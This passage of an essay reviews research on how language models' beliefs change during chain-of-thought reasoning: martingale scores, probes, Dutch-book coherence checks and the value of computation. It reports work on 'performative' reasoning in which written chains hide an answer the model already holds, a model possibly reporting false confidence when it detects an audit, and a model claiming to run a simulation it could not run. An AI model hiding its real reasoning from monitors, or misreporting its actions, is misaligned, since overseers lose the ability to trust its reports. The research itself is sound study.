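Another copy of GPT-4o, not the six models themselves, estimated the probabilities. It read each chain of thought as an independent observer and estimated how likely the claim seemed after each step. The scores therefore measure how the written reasoning changed a reader's estimate. Other judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Its estimates correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated about 20 problems.

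Random error in the starting belief can't produce a positive slope. Suppose the judge records b + e instead of b, where e is random and unrelated to anything else. The recorded change is then Δ − e, so an overestimate of the starting belief makes the later change look too low. For a perfect reasoner, the measured slope would be

−Var(e) / [Var(b) + Var(e)],

which is negative. If the true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the errors one of 10, the slope is −100/500, or −0.2. With errors of that size, a measured slope of +0.05 would imply a true slope of about +0.31. An error that affects the start and the end equally cancels out of the change, so it only shrinks the slope towards zero.

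Hindsight is a more serious problem. The instructions told GPT-4o to consider only the steps so far, but it had the whole chain in front of it when it filled in the earliest belief. Suppose that knowing the ending moves its estimate of the starting belief a fraction h of the way towards the final one. The recorded start is then b + hΔ and the recorded change is (1 − h)Δ. Even if the true changes are unrelated to the true starting beliefs, the slope is

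h(1 − h)Var(Δ) / [Var(b) + h²Var(Δ)],

which is positive. With h = 0.1 and changes that vary as much as the starting beliefs, it is 0.09. Single steps usually change a belief by less than that. If the variance of the changes is a quarter as large, the slope is 0.02, which is still more than half of the average score on forecasts. Agreement among judges can't rule this out, because all of them may have had the same hindsight. A judge that saw only the steps so far would avoid the problem.

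### Timid beginnings and overconfident endings

Even a perfectly measured positive slope has two possible explanations. If reasoning moves 100 claims from 70% to 80% and another 100 from 30% to 20%, the slope is 0.5 whether or not the claims are true.

| Share of the 70% claims that are true, and of the 30% claims that are false | Brier score before | Brier score after | Which beliefs were wrong |
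|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 | The first ones, which were too timid |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 | Both, by equal amounts |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.22 | The final ones, which were too confident |

In the first case, reasoning corrected a poor initial guess. In the last case, it made the model more confident than was justified. Only outcomes can distinguish the two, and the opinions on ChangeMyView have none. The scores therefore can't show by themselves that reasoning made the models' views worse.

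Zhao and colleagues give a clear example of the overconfident kind. As gpt-oss-20b spent longer on factual questions without a search tool, its wrong answers appeared earlier in the chain of thought and recurred more often.

Whichever explanation is right, a trader can make money from the pattern without knowing which claims are true. It buys a share in each 70% claim for 70 cents and sells it for 80 cents after the model finishes thinking. It sells a share in each 30% claim for 30 cents and buys it back for 20. The trader makes 10 cents per claim, or 20 dollars in total. Some prices can move against the trader without changing this average. If eight out of ten shares rise from 70 cents to 90 and the other two fall to 40, the trader gains 160 cents and loses 60, which is still a profit of 10 cents per claim.

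The Martingale Score is directly related to the profit from a trade like this. Let b̄ be the average starting belief, and suppose the trader buys bᵢ − b̄ shares of each claim i, where a negative number means selling. Its total profit is

Σ (bᵢ − b̄)Δᵢ = score × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)².

With a score of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in the starting beliefs, the profit is a quarter of a cent per claim at each step. Even a profit this small could not continue forever against a logical inductor.

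### The link with accuracy

He, Shirado and colleagues also compared the size of each Martingale Score with the Brier score of the same combination of model, prompt and method. On forecasts, combinations with larger Martingale Scores were less accurate. For chains of thought, their fitted line gives a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at 0.04. The relationship held after they controlled for model, prompt, method and kind of question. They say they did not demonstrate it for paper decisions alone.

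They conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy, but there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the link. A Brier score near 0.25 means that the forecasts were hardly better than always saying 50%. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false given everything the model can work out, a belief of b has an expected Brier score of

0.25 + (b − 0.5)².

Any movement away from 50% then makes the score worse, and a positive slope usually means that beliefs moved away from 50%. The same slope might accompany an improvement on questions that the models understood better. The study also found a small tendency for beliefs to move towards the truth during reasoning, so beliefs can change predictably and still improve slightly.

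### Beliefs that pass the test automatically

Some ways of measuring a belief can't fail the martingale test. *Thought Anchors* measures the importance of a sentence by fixing the chain of thought up to that point and sampling many continuations. Suppose 60% of the continuations end with "even", and the next sentence has two equally likely versions. If 90% of continuations end with "even" after one version, 30% must do so after the other, because the earlier percentage is by definition the average of the later ones. This holds for any model at any point. Even a model with badly wrong beliefs would pass, so the test is informative only for beliefs that the model states or that are measured in another way.

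*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids this problem by having the model answer one question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view, and tracking its probabilities for the next answer. The martingale property requires the current probabilities to equal the expected value of the probabilities after any number of further answers. The probabilities drifted at first, which violates the property, and then settled. Fine-tuning the model to be more consistent with itself reduced the drift without lowering accuracy. The settling resembles the convergence proved for logical inductors, but a belief can settle on a wrong answer.

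### Reading the answer before the text gives it

A judge that reads the chain of thought can miss a belief that the model hasn't written down. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting, partway through a chain, which of four options the model would finally choose:

- A probe used the network's internal activity on the text so far. (It was an attention probe, which learns which tokens to give the most weight.)
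- A forced answer cut the chain off and made the model choose at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named an option if the text had indicated one.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the broad exam MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B well from the start of the chain, while the monitor needed much more of the chain to do so. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

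Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but writes as though it were still working it out. To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe and the monitor gained accuracy along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so a considerable gap remained on hard questions.

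Two of R1's answers on MMLU-Redux illustrate the contrast. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times, although the probe predicted the model's eventual answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On a question about some Python code, the model first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

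Performative reasoning does not violate the martingale property. A belief that starts at 95% and stays there has not moved, and on an easy question that may be right. Such reasoning may waste tokens, but it does not necessarily mean the belief is biased.

### Why a readable answer may not be a decision

A probe that predicts a model's final answer may be detecting the word the model is about to write rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that just before a model writes a candidate's name, its internal activity must contain the information needed to write it. If that candidate is also the final answer, the probe could predict the answer correctly whether or not the model has settled on it.

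They separated the two using invented puzzles with several named candidates. In chains that had not yet named the right candidate, they looked at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong one. They trained one reader to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer.

| Model | Next name | Expected by chance | Final answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
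| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

In Qwen's conclusions, the reader identified the final answer no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote it, but 86% of the time one token before. The reader also detected an artificial final-answer signal that the researchers planted at a tenth of full strength, so it was sensitive enough to pick up weak signals of at least that kind.

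Han and colleagues also found a counterexample that limits their objection. In Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, a reader covering the whole text so far predicted the final answer to MMLU questions much better than it predicted the next name. That setting is closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The model, task, positions and type of reader all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so they could not tell which difference reversed the result.

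Forced answers raise a similar problem, because they show what a model would say if someone interrupted it but don't prove that it had already decided. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model claims to have chosen a number. When the user later asks what the number was and the model says "7", the question has changed the model's state, so the reply doesn't show that the model had chosen 7 beforehand.

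Experiments on AI safety forums have looked for changes in a model's beliefs as it works through logic and exam problems. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) tried to track a model's belief as it solved a logic problem, to find which parts of the chain influenced the answer and which were only made to sound plausible. They cut the chain off and asked the model how confident it was. *Exploring Belief States in LLM Chains of Thought* objects that a model might recognise the interruption as an audit and report a confidence it does not have.

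That project used probes instead, on 500 two-option exam questions. For Gemma-3 27B, the probes stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260, and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last ten tokens. This is weak evidence that the model had no earlier belief about the answer, because each probe used the activity at a single token. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes of this kind also failed in their experiments, while attention probes succeeded.

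### How much of a chain is deliberation?

The proportion depends on how hard the question is for the model. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains, or 41%, the probe was at least 90% confident of R1's answer throughout. Stopping each chain once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's performance. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the performance. Smaller models' answers became readable later. For a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

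Expressions of doubt are partly informative. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden insight in 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other chains. But changes of direction in the text did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe. On MMLU-Redux, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe, while GPT-OSS's changes of direction tended to precede one. The pattern also depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

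Other studies measure which steps affect the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, estimated each step's causal contribution and found that only a small share of the steps drove the model's prediction. *Thought Anchors* found that the influential sentences were often those in which the model planned or dealt with uncertainty.

A step that doesn't change the answer may still be deliberation, because it can change how confident the model should be. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives from a model's chains, its accuracy stayed the same but its confidence became much less reliable. Measures based only on the final answer therefore underestimate how much of a chain contributes to the model's beliefs.

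### Do models trust their own longer-considered answers?

If a logical inductor were given its own later probability for a claim, it would adopt that probability. To test this in a language model, one could ask for a quick probability, show the model the probability it gave after long reasoning on the same question, and see whether it adopts the later figure. No published experiment appears to have done this, though some have examined parts of the question.

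*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) comes closest to testing this. Models were given 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each. Without any reasoning, a model stated the probability that it would take each action. In separate runs, also without reasoning, it predicted the probabilities it would give after thinking step by step. Finally, it thought step by step and then gave its probabilities. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the probabilities it gave after reasoning than its immediate answers were.

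GPT-5.2 could therefore partly predict its later opinion, but its immediate opinion did not take this prediction into account, whereas a logical inductor's would. However, the dilemmas have no correct answer, and the probabilities describe what the model would do rather than whether a claim is true. The prompt for the prediction also told the model to consider its own biases and tendencies, so the two quick answers differed in more than whether they concerned its current or later opinion.

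Models sometimes predict their own behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with the models' real behaviour, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. These results concern behaviour, not reasoned verdicts, but they suggest that a model's forecast about itself may just be general knowledge about AI systems.

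In several experiments, researchers have shown models their own earlier work. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, had Qwen3.5-27B answer multiple-choice questions with a few sentences of reasoning, then gave it advice. Wrong advice did much less damage when the model's correct solution was in view. This effect was just as strong when Ni presented the solution as another participant's work, so the model was not giving special weight to its own judgement. Having the earlier solution in view also made mistakes harder to correct. A simple note with the right answer corrected 80% of the model's initial mistakes when that solution was absent, but only 23% when it was present.

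*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), a study of 78 moral dilemmas, did find that models were generally more influenced by an invented opinion when the prompt described it as their own previous answer than when it attributed the opinion to a user or another AI. But nothing suggested that the invented answer rested on longer thought.

The presence of a long argument can matter more than who wrote it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judged another model's answers much as they judged their own when they could see the other model's chain of thought. In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted one first-person sentence of confidence or doubt into the reasoning of nine open models, as if the model had written it, and each model then chose between answering and calling a tool. Switching from confidence to doubt typically raised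 tool use by about 21 percentage points, but the increase depended only weakly on whether the model could solve the problem alone.

Outside suggestions can also override a model's opinion. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, estimated how much weight models give their original beliefs when a tool or user proposes an answer. Bayes' theorem requires a weight of 1 on the logarithm of the original odds, but on arithmetic problems the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.4, a 90% belief (odds of 9 to 1) is treated like a 71% belief (2.4 to 1) before the suggestion has any effect. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when checking them separately.

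Longer reasoning can make models more resistant to users who push a wrong answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), two models at maximum reasoning effort never adopted the user's wrong answer, in 548 conversations for one and 648 for the other. The models could work out the answer again instead of relying on an earlier conclusion, so this does not directly test self-trust.

A direct test of whether a model trusts its later beliefs would show it the later probability without the reasoning behind it. Suppose a model gives a claim 40% when it answers quickly and 90% after a long chain of thought. If it trusts the later belief, its quick answer should move to about 90% when it is shown that figure. Control runs could attribute the 90% to another model, or to the same model after a short chain, to test whether the source and the amount of thinking matter. The claims would need known answers,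 because deference is a mistake when thinking makes confidence less accurate, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Kale's logic puzzles.

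## Do related probabilities fit together better after more thinking?

Suppose a model gives a claim A a probability of 60% and, in a separate conversation, gives "not A" 50%. A bettor sells the model a one-dollar ticket on A for 60 cents and another on "not A" for 50 cents. The bettor collects $1.10, pays $1 on whichever ticket wins, and keeps 10 cents. The bettor doesn't need to know anything about A to do this, whereas the bookmaker who beat the student on the digit of pi had to compute the digit first.

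Probabilities are coherent if no set of bets against them guarantees a profit. A logical inductor becomes fully coherent only in the limit. In language models, turning reasoning on makes some related probabilities fit together much better, but there is little evidence that reasoning for longer has the same effect. Models are also far more consistent within one conversation than across several.

### A score for inconsistent forecasts

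*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the bettor's profit to score a model's forecasts before the outcomes are known. It treats the forecasts as the opening prices of an automated market, which rewards a bettor for moving prices towards the truth. A bettor who moves a price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the claim is true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false. The score is the largest total the bettor can be sure of earning.

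In the opening example, the bettor does best by moving A to 55.05% and "not A" to 44.95%. This earns about 0.01 whether A is true or false. In general, if a model gives A probability a and "not A" probability b, the score is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent if it scores 0.01 or more, so the example is right at the threshold. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057, because the score gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

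Researchers ran ten kinds of consistency check on forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One check compares the answers to two wordings of the same question. Another tests the rule for conditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). The models answered each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check, which tests whether P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1, on 58% of the question pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles.

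The events had already happened, so the researchers could also compute Brier scores. A positive correlation here means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage score, all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Arbitrage score, conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
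| Arbitrage score, negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Statistical score, all ten checks | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Error rate on the MMLU exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The statistical score measures how many standard deviations the forecasts lie from what a consistent forecaster would produce. It predicted accuracy clearly better than the exam did, but the overall arbitrage score was only slightly better than the exam. Some of the link between consistency and accuracy therefore probably exists because stronger models are better at both. The conditional check stands out, but it is the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters.

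### Correcting forecasts by arbitrage

If inconsistent forecasts tend to be inaccurate, making them consistent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that writes a related question, has GPT-4o-mini forecast both, and returns the original question's forecast with the bettor's correction. It can also repeat the procedure on its corrected forecasts. When the related question is the negation of the original, four rounds require 16 forecasts instead of one, so the method uses extra inference-time compute to try to make forecasts more consistent.

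More rounds made the forecaster more consistent on the checks it used for correction, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy.

The opening example suggests why the gain in accuracy is small. Changing the forecasts from 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% lowers their combined squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if A is true, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if A is false. The combined error falls either way, but only by a tiny fraction. However, the corrected forecaster returns only the forecast for A, and moving that from 60% to 55% makes it less accurate if A is true.

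### Asking for a probability in one step and in parts

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = sum over all cases z of P(z) × P(X given z).

One item asks whether a fictional textile plant will close. The model reads reports from three news sources, along with records of how often two of them have been right. One source, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. On the evidence given, it is careful with probability 25.8%. The plant closes with probability 11.4% if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall probability is therefore

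0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, without showing the model its other answers. The residual is the gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the answer computed from the parts. The log-odds of p are log(p/(1 − p)). A model that got all the parts right but directly answered 40% would have a residual of about 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

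A residual could simply mean that the model's answers change with the wording. To separate this noise from lasting disagreement, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Residuals of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 would average out, whereas residuals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would show that the judgments themselves conflict. The persistent part is

√(average of r̄² − σ²/3),

where r̄ is a question's average residual over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers.

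| Model | Average residual | Persistent part | Persistent part clearly above zero? | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No | 6,700 |
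| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes | 1,100 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average residual, but most of GLM's inconsistency comes from the wording. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's inconsistency but leave most of Gemini's. DeepSeek's persistent part is larger than its average residual because the persistent part is computed from squares, which give extra weight to the few questions where DeepSeek was far off.

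Within every model, direct answers also tended to be less accurate when residuals were larger, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this link is automatic, because if the direct answer and the answer computed from the parts are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth, though the residual doesn't show which. When the two disagreed strongly, the computed answer was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, but the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku and DeepSeek.

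Longer reasoning did not predict greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they also differ from the others in training. Within a single model, harder questions may cause both longer reasoning and larger residuals, so Potash compared the three wordings of each question. Wordings that led to longer reasoning were no more or less coherent on average. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and all seven 95% intervals included zero.

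This is weaker evidence than an experiment that controlled the reasoning budget. The intervals run from −0.23 to +0.28, so they don't rule out modest effects in either direction. The models also chose how long to reason, and small differences between wordings may not show what would happen if the same model were given ten times the budget.

### What turning reasoning on changes

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and off as they revised probabilities in response to evidence. In one test, the models had to identify a fictional protein from measurements. The prompt gave the starting probabilities, the results, and the exact distribution of each measurement for every protein. The correct revised probabilities followed from this information by Bayes' theorem, so any remaining uncertainty about them was logical.

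In one example with four proteins, the correct answer was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma-4-31B gave them 64.3% and 35.7% with reasoning off, and exactly the right figures with reasoning on. It then typically kept checking its arithmetic for thousands of tokens, which could not improve the answer.

The other test, based on the game of 20 questions, measured coherence more directly. The researchers asked a model how likely each animal was to fit all the answers so far. They also asked how likely each individual answer was for each animal, and combined these probabilities using Bayes' theorem. If a model is coherent, the two results should match. Reasoning brought them much closer together for all three models tested with and without it, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

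Some of this improvement may come from how it was measured. In the 20-questions test, Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for models that were not reasoning and stated probabilities for models that were. These two measures can differ even when a model's reasoning is the same. This objection applies less to the protein results, because there the reasoning visibly supplied the missing calculation.

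Reasoning alone was not enough on a harder protein test that required numerical simulation. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running a simulation it could not run, and answered 84.7% when the correct probability for the protein was 26.1%. When it could run Python code, it answered 26.6%.

### One conversation or several

Filbry and colleagues also tested three models on 30 sets of forecasts, asking the related questions first in separate conversations and then in a single one. Some sets contained a claim and its negation, some contained two wordings of the same claim, and others contained a series of thresholds. In separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the sets. Two forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrate the problem:

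- It gave 35% to China blockading or quarantining Taiwan before September 2026, and 88% to China not doing so. Selling it both tickets would earn a sure 23 cents.
- It gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but 80% to Russia controlling at least 75% of it. The second claim cannot be true unless the first is, so a bettor would buy a ticket on the first and sell one on the second, for a sure profit of at least 20 cents.

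Within one conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B violated a rule in only one of the 30 sets.

The counts for separate conversations may overstate how inconsistent the forecasts are, because they include any deviation, however small, and the models sampled their answers with some randomness. The counts within a conversation may understate the inconsistency in the models' beliefs. A model that has just written 35% can get a matching answer for the negation by subtracting from 100%, even though the 35% may be badly wrong.

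In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a similar effect with forecasts of stock returns. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events made up of one, two or three of these ranges. When GPT-OSS-120B answered each question in its own session, a bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. When it answered all 14 together, almost no profit remained beyond what rounding could explain. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions.

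Differences between models were much larger. The guaranteed profit ranged from the 0.2 cents above to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while the average Brier scores of the 15 models were all between 0.197 and 0.216. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as the user mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, could also make GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent.

### Why these results are compatible

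With reasoning off, a model has to give a probability without writing out the calculation. Turning reasoning on lets it apply Bayes' theorem step by step, which can make a large difference. Once the calculation is complete, there is little left for more steps to correct. Potash compared different amounts of reasoning in seven models, all with reasoning on. Both results would follow if most of the improvement came from the first few hundred tokens.

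Separate calls can agree without sharing a record if each one reaches the correct answer. When Potash's simpler puzzles included every probability, all seven models were almost perfectly coherent. Their residuals were much larger when the evidence was verbal and the claim depended on several linked facts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. No standard calculation turns a word such as "usually" into a number, so two calls can use different but reasonable numbers and give probabilities that don't fit together. Thinking longer in one call cannot show the model which number it used in another.

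A logical inductor avoids this difficulty by publishing one list of prices that every trader can see. A model answering in separate conversations has no such list, although a developer could supply one by saving the model's earlier forecasts. A model could also consider the related questions privately before answering any of them. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to do this.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves that ordinary language-model training can produce such conflicts. Suppose half the writers of the training text assert A and half deny it, and 60% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 40% of those who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give A a probability of 60% after a formal prompt and 40% after an informal one. A bettor can then buy a bet that pays $1 if A is true for 40 cents and sell it for 60. In the training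 text, style is evidence of whether the writer asserts A, but a user's choice of style is not evidence of whether A is true. More data of the same kind would not remove the gap, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

### A bettor with a limit on its bets

Dragonevskiy also defines a form of resistance to betting that is close to the logical induction criterion. Let q(φ) be the model's probability for a claim φ, and let x(φ) be the number of shares that a bettor buys, with a negative number for sales. The bettor may trade at most one share in total. Its guaranteed profit is the smallest value of

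Σ x(φ) × (w(φ) − q(φ))

over all logically possible worlds w, where w(φ) is 1 if φ is true in that world and 0 if it is false. A model passes at level (k, ε) if no allowed bet on at most k related claims guarantees a profit above ε. In the opening example, the bettor would sell half a share of each claim for a sure profit of 5 cents, so the model fails at level 2 for any ε below 0.05.

Checking larger groups of claims can reveal conflicts that checking pairs misses. Suppose a program must output 0, 1 or 2, and a model gives each output a probability of 50%. If it also gives 50% to the negation of each, every pair of these probabilities is coherent. But the probabilities of the three outputs add up to 150%, so a bettor who sells a third of a $1 share in each output at these prices makes a sure profit of about 17 cents.

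This bettor differs from a trader in logical induction in several ways:

| | Bounded bettor | Trader |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | At most k related claims in one bet | Running time polynomial in the day number |
| Logical knowledge | Relations that the experimenter supplies | Theorems that the prover has listed so far |
| Past prices | Not used | Available |
| Test of success | A sure profit above ε at one set of prices | Possible gains without limit over all days, with limited possible losses |
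| Can it exploit coherent but wrong probabilities? | No | Yes, if a fast program can find a profitable pattern |

Neither test implies the other. A model that always leaves a sure profit of one cent passes the bounded test at ε = 0.01, but a trader could collect that cent every day, so the total profit would grow without limit. A single large inconsistent forecast is enough to fail the bounded test that day, though a logical inductor may also make one.

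The difference is even larger for the trader in the earlier worked example, which bet that a pattern would continue. The bounded bettor would refuse to make any of that trader's purchases, because it could not rule out a loss.

Dragonevskiy measured the bounded bettor's profits on four small models by reading the probability of their first answer token, so the experiment did not test the effect of thinking. Within one question format, the typical profit was close to zero. Between a Russian and an English format, it averaged 2 to 15 cents per share. Some of the apparent coherence came from extreme confidence. A model that gives one claim a probability near 1 and its negation a probability near 0 is coherent even if it is wrong about both, and the largest model in the test was almost fully confident on most questions.

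Another experiment trained a small model to reduce the bettor's profit. At first, half of the runs ended with probabilities that were coherent but useless, such as 50% for every claim. Adding a penalty for squared error on claims known to be true or false prevented this in eight of ten runs. The bettor's typical profit on negations fell to 0.15 cents, compared with 28 cents for models trained only on the task, with no loss of accuracy. Feedback about the truth plays a similar role in logical induction, where the prover's theorems determine which traders gain.

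### What a finite set of checks can show

If some combination of bets against a set of probabilities guarantees a profit, the probabilities are incoherent. Finding no such combination is weaker evidence of coherence, because another question may still reveal a conflict. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to a test can raise the guaranteed profit or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

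Testing every small group of claims is possible in principle but soon takes a lot of computation. A thousand claims contain 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four. For any fixed group size, the work grows only polynomially with the number of claims. But checking whether all the probabilities fit together is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method works for every set of claims.

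Even a complete check would miss some of what a trader can exploit. The student who gives 50% to "even" and 50% to "odd" for every digit of pi passes every negation check, but still loses to a trader that computes the digits. Similarly, Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, notes that a check without known answers can sometimes prove that forecasts are miscalibrated, but a result of zero does not prove that they are calibrated.

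Incoherence does not imply miscalibration either. Suppose a model assigns A a probability of 100% when A is true and 0% when it is false, but always assigns 50% to "not A". If A is true half the time, both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. Yet the two probabilities add up to 150% when A is true and 50% when it is false, so a bettor can profit every time.

No finite set of checks can show that a model resists every efficient bettor. Nor can it show that the model won't do so in the long run, since a logical inductor may be incoherent for any finite time. Finite checks can measure whether a particular kind of sure profit shrinks as a model thinks for longer. The experimenter would have to keep the claims the same while varying the thinking budget, and ask about each claim in a separate conversation so that the model could not copy an earlier answer or calculate a new one from it by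 subtraction. The test should also include kinds of check that the model has not been trained or corrected on, because the gains from Paleka and colleagues' corrections did not reliably carry over to other checks.

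## Do reasoning models act as if they value further thinking?

A reasoner values further thinking if it thinks longer when it expects the result to be worth the extra computation. Reasoning models write more on harder questions, as they might if they were making this judgement. But when several questions shared one budget, models mostly worked through them in the order given, and a question's point value had little effect on how much they wrote about it. Training and outside software can improve how models divide their thinking between questions, but people then decide how heavily to weigh the computation used.

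### The value of one more step

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as a decision in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Suppose a reasoner can answer now or first carry out a computation c. Let Q(a) be the payoff it currently expects from giving answer a, and Q′(a) the payoff it will expect after c. The value of computation is

VOC(c) = E[max Q′(a)] − max Q(a) − cost(c),

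where each maximum runs over the possible answers. In words, it is the expected payoff from thinking first and then giving the best answer, minus the expected payoff from answering now, minus the cost of the thinking. The reasoner should continue as long as some available computation has a positive value.

Suppose a reasoner is 60% sure that a digit of pi is even and can win a prize for the right answer. One more step of work costs $1 and will move its probability to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. It will answer "even" at 90% and be right 90% of the time, or switch to "odd" at 30% and be right 70% of the time. The step therefore raises its chance of winning from 60% to 80%.

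| Prize | Expected payoff now | Expected payoff after the step | Gain | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6.00 | $8.00 | $2.00 | +$1.00 |
| $5 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $2 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.40 | −$0.60 |

When the reasoner should stop depends on what the step reveals. Suppose the prize is $10 and each step costs $1. If the reasoner reaches 90% for "even", it already expects $9 from answering. More thinking can add at most $1, which would only cover the cost of another step, so it should answer. If it reaches 30% instead, it expects only $7 from answering "odd". A second step that settled the question would add $3, a net gain of $2, so it should continue.

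Thinking can change a belief without being worthwhile. If the step could only move the probability from 60% to 55% or 65%, the reasoner would answer "even" in both cases and would have wasted its dollar. If the payoff depended on the Brier score instead, any expected movement in the belief would bring some expected gain.

An ideal reasoner would never refuse to think further if thinking took no time or compute. It expects its estimate of each answer's payoff to stay the same on average, and it can switch if another answer comes to look better, so the expected gain is never negative. Language models have no such guarantee, since longer reasoning sometimes makes their answers worse.

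Looking only one step ahead can also be a mistake. Suppose settling the digit takes two steps that cost $1 each, and the first step alone leaves the probability at 60%. The first step by itself loses $1, so a reasoner that judged each step separately would never start, even though the two steps together raise the expected payoff from $6 to $10, a net gain of $2.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, and a similar difficulty made Savage suspect a paradox. In practice, a reasoner can use a rough estimate that takes much less computation than the thinking it controls.

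### How to recognise a response to value

Difficulty is a poor guide to the value of thinking. These four invented questions show why:

| Question | Points | Chance of being right now | Chance after 1,000 more tokens | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 95% | 98% | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 10 | 40% | 80% | 4.0 |
| Very hard | 10 | 2% | 4% | 0.2 |
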